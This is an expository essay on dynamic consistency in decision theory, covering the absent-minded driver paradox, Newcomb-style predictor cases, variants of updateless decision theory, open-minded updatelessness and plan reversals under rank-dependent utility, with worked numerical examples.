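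The reversal is easiest to see when the driver does not randomise. He plans to continue at every exit, then comes to one. Because his plan takes him past both exits on every trip, he thinks this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. He wants to leave, although his tastes have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit.

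He cannot settle on leaving either. If he always leaves at exits, he never reaches the second one, so he must now be at the first, where he ought to continue.

Randomising does not remove the conflict. Under the best plan the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he sees an exit he gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. Suppose he now reconsiders p for the rest of the trip. At the first exit the value is 4p − 3p², as before. At the second it is p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. His expected value is

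0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He had planned to continue two times in three and now wants to continue one time in three. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, and that policy is worth only about 1.19 when he considers it in the bar.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two plausible principles conflict. One is that the driver should not reopen a decision unless his information or tastes have changed, and the other is that he should maximise expected utility given what he now believes. They regard commitment to the original plan as obviously the right rule, but take no firm view on how to resolve the conflict.

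The cancellation proof does not apply because it divides a policy's value between an event E and its complement, exactly one of which occurs. Milano and Perea (2023) point out in *Rational updating at the crossroads* that reaching the first exit and reaching the second are not mutually exclusive. The driver can reach the second exit only by passing the first, and his own choice affects how likely he is to get there.

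Milano and Perea also show that the conflict disappears from a version of the story without these features. In this version, a driver who is absent-minded at an exit drives past without noticing it, and chance decides whether this happens at the first exit, the second, both or neither. If the probability is 0.3 for the first only and 0.1 for both, planning to leave is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3, and planning to continue is worth 1. If he notices an exit, he can rule out having missed both. Leaving is then worth 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33, which is still better than continuing. Ruling out that branch can't change which plan is better, because it led to the motel under either plan. But the problem has changed, since what he forgets no longer depends on what he does.

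A more ordinary kind of forgetting can also cause a reversal, as in this variation on another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples. A man sees a coin land. He can take 2 at once, or wait and name the result in the evening, by which time he will have forgotten it. A correct answer pays 3 if the coin landed heads and 4 if it landed tails, and a wrong answer costs him 6. His best plan is to take the 2 on heads and, on tails, to wait and answer "tails". This is worth 3 on average. But if he sees heads, he would rather wait and answer "heads", for 3 instead of 2. His plan must give the same evening answer in both branches, so changing it to "heads" would make it wrong for tails. If he waits after seeing heads and then answers "tails" as originally planned, he loses 6.

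### Whether the driver has a reason to change his plan

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning stage and at the exit differ, but that there is no inconsistency. They think the mistake is to let the driver reconsider p for the whole trip. At an exit he can decide only what to do there, though he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit.

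Suppose he treats his probability of continuing at the other exit as fixed at 2/3 and assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit.

- If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues, he gets 1 at the second exit. At the first he goes on to the other exit, where his prospects are worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Overall, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

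He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he expected to continue at the other exit with a higher probability than the plan specifies, he would want to leave at this one, and if he expected a lower probability, he would want to continue. The best plan is therefore the only stable one by this test.

Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this approach in their original paper and proved that a best plan always passes the test. But an inferior plan can pass it too. Suppose leaving at the first exit yields 2, leaving at the second yields 0 and continuing to the motel yields 3. The best plan is always to continue, which yields 3. A driver who plans always to leave gets 2, and when he sees an exit he knows it is the first. If he continued this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he stays with a plan that yields 1 less than the best one. Aumann and colleagues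 accept that the driver can coordinate his choices only before he sets out.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) respond to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They accept this as a possible account of the driver's situation, but not as the only one. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead him to treat a change of action at this exit as an isolated event when he knows that he will face identical circumstances later. Milano and Perea similarly object that the driver is the same person with the same way of reasoning at both exits, so if he finds a good argument for leaving at one, he will presumably find it at the other.

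Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the paradox comes from how the problem is formulated, and that a decision problem should never treat two points on the same path as a single decision point. He replaces the driver with two agents who share the same payoffs, and lets chance decide which of them reaches an exit first. If both agents must follow the same policy, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. If their policies can differ, there is another equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because they get 4 or 0 with equal probability. No single driver could achieve this, and Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone in the driver's position would think of himself as two independent people.

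The driver's valuation of the trip also changes. In the bar he values the best plan at 4/3, but at an exit he values the same plan at 1.6. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, whose contribution to the debate Piccione and Rubinstein summarise, observe that at the exit he would turn down an offer of 4/3 to give up the trip, although he would have thought the offer fair in the bar.

*The Forgetful Passenger*, another paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, illustrates that such a change need not be a mistake. Half of the passenger's trips end at A after one stop, and the rest go on to a second stop and then end at B or C with equal probability. At each stop he can buy a lottery ticket for $30 that pays $100 if he ends at C. If he buys a single ticket at the start, he loses $5 on average. But if he cannot tell the stops apart and buys at both, he gains $5 on average, because his chance of reaching C has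 risen to one half at the second stop. He therefore has good reason to buy a ticket at the stops even though he would have refused it at the start.

### Evidential reasoning at the exit

An evidential driver takes whatever probability he adopts at one exit as evidence that he adopts it at the other too, so he does not treat his choice there as fixed. His decision then depends on how he divides his belief between the two exits. Piccione and Rubinstein describe two rules for dividing it and say they have no firm view on which is right.

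The driver can use either of two rules to calculate the probability that he is at the first exit. Under one, he imagines making the trip many times and takes the share of exits he sees that are first exits. In 300 trips under the best plan, he would see 300 first exits and 200 second exits, which gives the probability of 0.6 used above. Under the other, he starts with the probability he gave each complete trip in the bar and divides it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. Of the 300 trips, 100 end at the first exit and 200 reach both, so the probability that he is at the first exit is (100 + 100)/300, or 2/3.

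An evidential driver who counts trips keeps to his plan. He sees an exit on every trip, so seeing one doesn't rule out any trip, and each keeps its original probability. The expected value of adopting p is 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, so he again chooses 2/3.

If he counts exits, trips that reach two of them get double weight, and the expected value of adopting p becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

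The table compares the policies that drivers with different ways of reasoning settle on.

| How the driver reasons at an exit | Probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Counts exits, keeps that belief fixed, and reconsiders both choices | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Counts exits and reconsiders only the present choice | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Counts exits and reasons evidentially | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
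| Counts trips and reasons evidentially | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Neither rule recovers the plan by itself. A driver who reconsiders only the present choice has to count exits to recover it. If he counted trips under the best plan, leaving would have an expected payoff of 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would no longer be indifferent. Milano and Perea report that Wolfgang Schwarz reached the same conclusion in a 2015 paper, in which evidential theory's answer depends on the rule for self-location. Milano and Perea relate the rules to the "thirder" and "halfer" positions on the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a sleeper wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot remember an earlier waking.

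Milano and Perea defend 0.53. They model the driver as uncertain about both the time and the trip. With two time periods and three possible trips, there are six possibilities, and seeing an exit rules out the one in which it is the second period and he left the highway in the first. Conditioning on this gives the same probabilities as counting exits. On their account, the driver learns something at an exit, so his change of policy is an ordinary response to new information.

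There is also an argument from sure loss. Suppose a bookmaker offers the driver one bet before he sets out and another at every exit he reaches. Milano and Perea prove that the bookmaker can guarantee a profit unless the driver's beliefs at the exit match those of someone who counts exits. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a coin toss decides whether an agent passes through a certain point once or twice, and the agent cannot tell the visits apart. At each visit it can accept a bet that wins 1.1 if there is only one visit and loses 1 if there are two. An agent who counts trips gives each case a probability of one half and accepts. But if there are two visits, it loses the bet twice, so its average loss is 0.45.

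This argument assumes that the agent evaluates each bet as if it were accepting it only once. An evidential agent would know that accepting now means accepting on both visits, so it would weigh a gain of 1.1 against a loss of 2 and decline. Milano and Perea make the same assumption about bets in their proof because, they argue, the driver has no immediate control over the other exit. Yet when they derive 0.53, they let him set a single p for both exits. If he evaluates bets that way too and counts trips, he weighs the total winnings on each trip by the trip's original probability, so no combination of bets that he finds favourable could lose on every trip.

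### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

These reversals are faults only if an agent's separate choices ought to match the policy it would choose if it made them all at once. Schwarz argues in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that the choices of an agent who follows causal decision theory need not match that policy, even when the agent learns nothing relevant about the world between them.

Schwarz's example builds on Newcomb's problem, which resembles the case of the blindfolded hitchhiker. An agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box. A predictor has put money in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. In Schwarz's version, adapted from Arif Ahmed, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box may contain $100. The agent can take one box or both, or toss a coin to decide, and the predictor cannot predict how the coin will land.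 Before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |
| Coin, bet "right" (average) | 75 | −25 |
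| Coin, bet "wrong" (average) | 125 | 25 |

Schwarz holds that a causal agent can rationally choose an option only if it still looks best once the agent believes it will choose that option. An agent that has settled on one box and "right" expects a full box, so it prefers both boxes and "wrong", for 175. If it settles on that instead, it expects an empty box and prefers one box and "wrong". Only tossing the coin and betting on "wrong" is stable. The box is then as likely to be full as empty, the expected payoff is 75, and no alternative has a higher one.

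An agent that faces the choices one at a time knows that it will later bet on "right", because the predictor is reliable. If it expects to take one box, it also expects that box to be full, so one box would bring 125 and both boxes only 25. Taking one box is therefore stable. Taking both is also stable but is worth only 25, and Schwarz's version of causal theory selects the best stable option. The agent therefore takes one box, bets on "right" and receives 125, 50 more than it could expect from choosing a whole plan.

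Whatever the box contains, the coin plan is at least as good as what this agent does, since it pays the same if the box is full and 100 more if it is empty. But an agent that controls both choices at once cannot rationally settle on taking one box, and the predictor knows this, so the box is less likely to be full. Having a choice between plans is therefore bad news about the agent's circumstances. Given some assumptions about how well the agent can foresee its own later choices, Schwarz proves that this explains every case in which an agent following his version of causal theory cannot carry out a plan that it would choose.

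Ahmed had used the original example, without the coin, against causal decision theory. Defenders of the theory say an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes because doing so is certain to leave it better off than taking one. In Ahmed's sequence, however, a causal agent that bets on "right" makes a pair of choices that is certain to leave it worse off than another pair would. One box with "right" pays 50 less than both boxes with "wrong", whether the opaque box is full or empty.

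In an earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz responded to Ahmed by arguing that an agent directly controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of another person. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma may each do as well as they can and still end up worse off than if both had acted otherwise. He thinks this does not show that either player chose badly, and that one agent's choices at different times may combine just as poorly.

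The explanation in terms of bad news does not extend to Parfit's hitchhiker or to counterfactual mugging, where being able to settle the whole policy in advance is good news because it gets the hitchhiker a lift and gives the other agent a chance of $10,000. The argument from control does extend to both cases. A hitchhiker who has reached the city can no longer affect whether the driver stops, and an agent that has seen tails cannot affect what Omega would have done on heads.

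A commenter on Schwarz's post described a sequence in which a causal agent would gain by choosing both steps together. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with and has left it empty, put $100 in the next, and put a bill for $100 in the remaining one. If x is the agent's probability that it will keep its box, keeping is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is better by 40 whatever x is, so the agent always pays $60 and ends up with an empty box. If it could choose a whole plan, it would never pick A and exchange it for B, because picking B at the start would save the $60.

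Schwarz replied that a causal agent cannot rationally choose any of the three boxes, because once it expects to end up with one, another looks better. The agent can toss a coin or remain undecided, and it then learns something new when it finds out which box it has, so the case may fall outside the conditions of his proof. He conceded that the example was still worrying and might mean that something goes wrong once agents learn things between their choices.

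## Choosing a whole policy from the prior

Predictors and forgetting can lead an agent to abandon its plan if it re-ranks its options after an observation. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) never re-ranks them. It treats the whole decision tree as one choice among policies and proceeds in four steps.

1. It lists every policy, meaning every way of assigning an action to each observation it might make.
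2. It calculates each policy's expected utility under the prior, counting every branch and any effect the policy has on predictors.
3. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility.
4. When it makes an observation, it looks up the action that this policy assigns to it.

Suppose a homeowner assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to a storm this year. If there is a storm, she can claim for the damage, and after a calm year she can submit a false claim, worth 10, that nobody will detect. Her insurer is very good at predicting whether clients will be honest. It pays 100 on a storm claim if it predicts that the client would have stayed honest after a calm year, and 40 otherwise.

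| Policy | Storm (0.2) | Calm (0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only after a storm | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Claim in either case | 40 | 10 | 16 |
| Claim only after a calm year | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Never claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the year turns out calm. If the homeowner updates and chooses again, she compares 10 for a false claim with 0 for no claim, and submits the false claim. If she is updateless, she follows the best policy for a calm year and claims nothing. Honesty lowers her expected utility by 0.8 × 10 = 8 on the calm branch and raises it by 0.2 × 60 = 12 on the storm branch. After a storm, she would claim either way, because that choice doesn't affect the calm branch.

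The updateless homeowner is consistent because she uses a single ranking of policies, with values of 20, 16, 8 and 0, whether or not she has seen the weather. The cancellation proof for ordinary trees instead shows that two rankings, one before an observation and one after it, must agree. Her ranking stays the same as long as her prior, her utilities and her estimates of what each policy would cause do not change, and she breaks ties the same way each time. The absent-minded driver also keeps to his plan under this procedure, because reaching an exit does not change which probability of continuing is best under his prior.

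This kind of consistency doesn't show that a policy is good, since an agent that picked the worst policy under its prior and stuck to it would be equally consistent. The case for UDT therefore depends on expected utility under the prior being the right standard.

### Dai's proposal and his correction

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) presented the idea as a design for an artificial agent. The post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as *Timeline of decision theory* notes. In Dai's design, the agent thinks of itself as an algorithm, S, that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is a program that runs S at certain points. A predictor that simulates the agent also runs S, or something logically equivalent to it, so the agent's choice of output also determines what the simulation returns.

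McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. On receiving X, the algorithm scores each output Y by

EU_X(Y) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a possible history of all the programs the agent cares about, and U(E) is the utility of that history. M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of E if the algorithm were to return Y on input X. Dai left open how an agent could form such probabilities when it cannot work out every logical consequence of its choice.

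In the formula, the agent does not condition on having received X, so histories in which it never receives X stay in the sum. It can ignore any of these that its output doesn't affect, without setting their probability to zero, because they add the same amount to every option.

Dai uses an urn example to show that choosing a whole policy from the prior can reproduce ordinary learning. The urn holds five red and five white balls, and an agent must state the probability of red before each draw. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Its answer after one red ball affects its score only in sequences that begin with red, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those. The best policy is therefore to say 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as a Bayesian would.

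In February 2010 Dai reported a flaw in this first version, now called UDT1 or UDT1.0. In his example, an agent is copied, and the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it would imply that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it would imply that copy 2 chooses B, both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

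Dai's correction, UDT1.1, scores whole mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the score of a mapping f is

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E),

and the agent returns whatever the best mapping gives for the input it received. There are four mappings here. Two give both copies the same letter and are worth nothing, and the other two are worth $10. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, say in favour of A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, so each gets $10.

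The flaw also affects a single agent when only one of its branches happens. Suppose that after a coin flip the agent may ask for $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if a predictor finds that it would have asked for a different amount had the coin landed the other way.

| | Would ask for $10 on tails | Would ask for $20 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for $10 on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Asks for $20 on heads | 0 | 20 |

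A UDT1.0 agent that believes it would ask for $10 on tails does best to ask for $10 on heads, and the same reasoning on tails confirms the belief. UDT1.1 compares all four policies and asks for $20 in both cases. *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts on turning the theory into a usable algorithm, likens the agent's possible selves to players in a game who share one utility function. They may all be stuck at an inferior outcome because none of them can improve the result by changing only their own move.

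A UDT1.0 agent can succeed in these cases. If each copy in Dai's example already believed that copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, each would find it best to choose accordingly. But UDT1.0 does not specify where this belief would come from, and UDT1.1 does not require it.

### Commitment, self-modification and resolve

People often describe an updateless agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, though it does not make these commitments. To precommit, as Odysseus did, an agent must see the problem coming and have the means to bind itself. If the homeowner first learns how her insurer works at the end of a calm year, it is too late to sign a contract that penalises false claims, but she can still follow the policy that was best.

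*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendations but explains them by a separate reason the agent has to follow them, something like "cooperating with your past self". According to the post, people find the recommendations easier to accept in this form than as a theory of rational decision.

Self-modification is a more general form of precommitment, in which an agent rewrites its own decision rule before the event. A causal decision theorist who could do this would make itself only partly updateless. It would rewrite itself to be honest with insurers who assess it in future, so that they predict honesty, but it would go on making false claims to insurers who have already assessed it, because it regards those assessments as beyond its influence. An updateless agent would be honest with both, because each insurer's prediction depends on the agent's policy.

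*UDT1.01* gives a practical reason for avoiding the need to self-modify. If an AI system would replace its decision rule as soon as it could rewrite itself, its designers' work on that rule would be wasted. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, which it calls "tiling". Earlier research mostly concerned agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to this approach because it limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Agents that reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle, and the paper sketches basic tiling results for expected-utility maximisers under several versions of UDT.

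A resolute agent needs no binding device either, but it follows the plan it actually made. Suppose the homeowner had planned to make false claims because of an arithmetic error. If she were resolute, she would have a reason to carry out that plan, whereas if she were updateless, she would redo the calculation and stay honest.

### The number of policies

With two observations and two actions, the homeowner had four policies to compare. With ten observations she would have 1,024, and with twenty she would have more than a million. In general, an agent with A actions and k possible observations has A^k policies.

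The number of policies grows even faster if observations arrive in sequence, because a policy must specify an action for every possible history. An agent that makes a yes-or-no observation at each of five steps, and acts before each one, has 31 possible decision points. With two actions at each point, it has 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. With ten steps, it has 1,023 decision points, and the number of policies has 308 digits.

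In an ordinary decision tree, the agent can choose separately at each point and still arrive at the best policy. But a predictor can make the payoff depend on any combination of choices. For every policy, there is a possible environment that gives a high payoff if the agent follows that policy exactly and a low one if it deviates anywhere. A search that skipped some policies could therefore miss the only good one.

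Writing down how such an environment responds to every policy is as hard as searching through the policies. *UDT1.01* observes that UDT1.1 relies on an enormous amount of information about its environment, even though it never updates. That information is all in the prior, and the theory doesn't explain how it got there.

### Local estimates in UDT1.01

*UDT1.01* replaces the full search with an evaluation of one action at a time. The agent asks how taking an action slightly more often in its current situation would change expected utility across the whole tree. This method is close to Dai's first version. It requires much less calculation than the full search, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

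The calculation relies on a restriction that the series calls local affineness. Suppose the homeowner became 10 percentage points more likely to submit a false claim after a calm year. This may change her chance of making some other observation, but the size of that effect must not depend on what she would do elsewhere in the tree. The agent can then record each choice's effect on each observation separately. With two actions and ten yes-or-no observations, this takes about 4 million numbers, compared with more than 10³⁰⁰ for an unrestricted environment.

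Even if effects on probabilities add up in this way, effects on utility may not. In the series' "Surprise Game", an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the probability that the monster is prepared equals the agent's own probability p of fighting. The policy is worth

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.5625. If the agent thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, it would gain by fighting slightly more often. If it thinks it fights more than that, it would gain by playing safe slightly more often.

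The agent works out which action it would gain most from taking slightly more often, then takes that action. If it has accurate beliefs about itself, it cannot settle on always fighting or always playing safe. Its estimate of p stays near 1/4, and over many encounters it fights about a quarter of the time.

Two further assumptions are that the agent can estimate its own policy fairly well and that a sequence of small improvements leads to a good policy. According to the series, the second should hold in practice when a policy has very many adjustable parts. It fails in the earlier coin example, where an agent that asks for $10 on both sides would lose by moving slightly towards $20 on either side.

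### A prior that may be wrong

Because an updateless agent ranks policies only under its prior, it may choose a different policy under a different prior. Honesty is the homeowner's best policy only if she gives a storm a probability above 1/7. At a probability of 0.1, claiming in either case scores 13 and honesty scores 10.

She can still learn. If her prior allows for several storm rates, her policy can depend on the weather records, just as the predictions in Dai's urn depended on earlier draws. After records with many storms, honesty would be the better policy even if it scored worse on average across all possible records. But she never reduces the weight of a branch that her choice still affects, even if she has clearly seen that it did not occur.

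*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. An agent loses a coin toss and pays Omega for the sake of the prize it would have received had it won. A week later Omega makes the same offer and says it is using the same toss. The prior still gives each result a probability of one half, so an agent with a fixed prior should pay again and keep paying every week, even though it has long known that it lost the toss.

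It can also be unclear how much ignorance a prior should contain. Instead of tossing a coin, Omega could check whether some digit of π is odd. If nobody has calculated that digit, even odds seem reasonable, and an agent might still act on them after calculating it. But it is hard to imagine an agent that understood the offer and did not already know whether the second digit is odd.

A bad prior can also trap the agent in a rigid policy. Suppose the prior gives some weight to an environment that rewards this policy from the start and severely punishes any departure from it. Observations that seem to refute this hypothesis may not help, because the agent can always suppose that it is on an unrealised branch and that its actions there determine what happens at the start.

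Local affineness offers some protection against such traps, because it limits the total influence of later choices on any one observation, provided the model always yields genuine probabilities. If three choices could each raise the probability of one observation by 0.5, whatever the agent did elsewhere, a policy that made all three would raise it by 1.5, which is impossible. As a rough test, the agent can compare the probability of reaching its present situation with the influence its choice there has on the start. If the probability is much larger, the ordinary consequences of the choice will usually decide what the agent does. In situations it considered very improbable, however, it may go on deferring to the start indefinitely.

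### Leaving some observations to later judgement

*UDT1.01* distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent can write an entry in its policy beforehand, from unplanned ones. Many unplanned observations are results of the agent's own calculations. To choose a good policy, the homeowner must estimate how accurately the insurer predicts and how much a false claim would lower her settlement. These estimates affect what she does, but they are not entries in her policy. She could add an entry for each possible result of her calculations, but choosing those entries well would require further calculations, with results of their own.

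The series therefore lets the agent respond to unplanned observations when they arrive. The general argument for waiting is that the agent can then choose with more information. Suppose one of two repair firms will do work worth 1 and the other will do work worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Choosing now has an expected value of 0.5, while choosing after finding out which is better has a value of 1. Waiting loses this advantage if the agent expects its later self to misjudge the options, or if it faces an opponent who can see a commitment made now but cannot predict a later choice.

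The algorithm adds up the effects of an action and uses the beliefs of a different self for each kind of effect.

| Effect of the action | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On what happens next | Its present beliefs |
| On earlier events, through a prediction | Those of the past self that the prediction affected |
| On another branch | Those of the last self that did not know which branch would occur |

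After a calm year, the homeowner would judge the value of a false claim by what she now believes. She would judge its effect on a storm settlement by what she believed just before she learned how the weather would turn out. A fourth term corrects for mistakes that her past self expected her to make. The direct stakes can still outweigh the rest of the sum if they turn out to be far larger than her past self imagined.

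The agent only needs a rough estimate of how its action affects expected utility, as its past selves would have seen it, and does not have to trace the effect on every other branch. In the example with ten yes-or-no observations, this reduces the 4 million numbers to a few thousand, though the total still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The main result concerns an agent that decides, for each plannable situation, which algorithm to run on the unplanned information. Whatever mixture of algorithms it uses, running UDT1.01 slightly more often improves expected utility at least as much as running any alternative slightly more often. The proof needs assumptions that the series describes as worryingly strong. UDT1.01 also failed when combined directly with a logical inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, so it lacks a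 ready source for the estimates it needs.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Another response is to let the agent correct its prior. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that discover possibilities they had never conceived of. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps its policy. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have held at the outset if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and follows the best policy under that prior. This differs from conditioning because the agent constructs a new prior and does not rule out any branches.

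In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before she chooses whether to dare or swerve. She gets −10 if both dare, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would dare regardless, and dares if it foresees that she would swerve in response. Alice therefore adopts the policy of always daring and expects to get 0.

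She has not considered that the predictor might be "crazy" and dare no matter what she does. If c is the prior probability of a crazy predictor, always daring is worth −10c and swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1, so the second policy is better if c is above 0.1.

Suppose the possibility that the predictor dares occurs to her only after it has dared. If she decides that she should have given it a probability of 0.5, always daring scores −5 and she swerves. If she decides on 0.05, always daring scores −0.5 and she keeps to that policy. A normal predictor would have swerved against it, but this one has dared, so she will certainly crash. In both cases she has changed her prior but is still updateless.

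An open-minded agent can be exploited. If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once the crazy type occurs to her, it can dare so that she thinks of that type. She then gets −1, whereas the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both optimal under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer optimality, because an agent that endorses its revised prior has already taken the risk of exploitation into account.

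*Open-minded updatelessness* raises a concern about AI systems that commit early to gain an advantage over rivals, before they have thought of everything relevant. A commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent gives up no expected value by the standard it now accepts, since it does what would have been best under the prior it should have had.

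That standard depends on how an agent should set its prior after such a discovery. One proposal keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities and makes room for the new one. Macé and colleagues note the objection that the discovery may itself affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, takes the arguments that support a single set of norms for responding to evidence and applies them to new awareness. He finds that they support several different norms, some apparently too weak and others too strong, and concludes that rationality constrains changes in awareness much less than responses to evidence. Two open-minded agents with the same history could therefore reconstruct different priors and follow different policies.

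New awareness gives the agent no reason to change its prior in the repeated toss, because the agent knew from the start that it might lose. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original proposal also allowed an agent to revise its prior by reflecting on how priors ought to be set. The agent could then adopt a more objective prior if it came to think that there was one. But if reflection could lead it to a prior that already took the result of the toss into account, the agent would be updating after all. Open-minded proposals therefore need a principled way to distinguish correcting a prior from learning from evidence.

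## Why rules for risk and ambiguity reverse their plans

The cancellation proof covers only agents that score a policy by a probability-weighted sum of utilities. Under many rules for risk and ambiguity, how much an outcome counts depends on what else could happen. A payoff on an unrealised branch can then raise one policy's score more than another's, even though both policies yield it. An agent that follows such a rule may abandon its plan in a simple gamble, even with perfect memory and no predictor.

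### Weighting outcomes by rank

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two people who would both choose one cup of coffee over a coin toss for two cups or none. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other, a coffee lover, would enjoy both cups equally but cares more about being sure of some coffee than about the chance of extra. Expected utility theory has to represent both people with a utility function that levels off after one cup, although this misdescribes how much the coffee lover enjoys the second cup.

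Rank-dependent utility keeps the two attitudes apart. The agent ranks the possible utilities of an option from worst to best, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and scores the option by

V = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, and r is an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The agent counts the worst outcome in full and then adds each improvement, weighted by r(Pᵢ). If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability. A coffee lover with this function values the coin toss at 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 cups and prefers the single cup.

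John Quiggin proposed a rule of this kind in 1982 and called it "anticipated utility". Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Lara Buchak's 2013 risk-weighted expected utility is formally identical, but that Buchak wanted to say how people may rationally choose, while Quiggin wanted to describe how they do choose.

The same score can be written as a sum of utilities, each multiplied by a decision weight. The weight of an outcome is r(the chance of doing at least as well) minus r(the chance of doing better). With r(p) = p², a 10 per cent chance of the best outcome has a weight of 0.01, while a 10 per cent chance of the worst has a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the ranking of the outcomes changes, their weights change too, even if their probabilities stay the same.

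### A reversal with known probabilities

Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² values money at its face amount. It has a 60 per cent chance of receiving 4,000. Otherwise it must choose between A, a sure 3,000, and B, an 80 per cent chance of 4,000.

A plan to choose A gives the agent a certain 3,000 and a 60 per cent chance of 1,000 more, so the plan is worth 3,000 + 0.6² × 1,000 = 3,360. A plan to choose B gives it a total chance of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 of getting 4,000, so that plan is worth 0.92² × 4,000 = 3,385.6. The agent therefore plans to choose B. But if it does not get the outright prize, B is worth only 0.8² × 4,000 = 2,560, and the agent takes the sure 3,000 instead.

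| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 3,360 | 3,385.6 |
| On reaching the choice | 3,000 | 2,560 |

The reversal happens because winning with B changes rank. With r(p) = p², the agent gives the least weight to the best-ranked part of its prospects. Before the draw, the outright prize occupies that part, and a win with B ranks behind it. Once the outright prize is gone, winning with B is the best remaining outcome, so it counts for less.

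The branch with the choice covers the worst 40 per cent of the agent's prospects and has a total weight of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Under the B policy, the 32 per cent chance of winning there has a weight of 0.92² − 0.6² = 0.4864, or 76 per cent of the branch's weight. When B stands alone, winning has only 64 per cent of the weight. Since 3,000 is 75 per cent of 4,000, B is better than A only if winning has more than 75 per cent of the weight. The agent therefore plans to choose B but prefers A when the choice stands alone.

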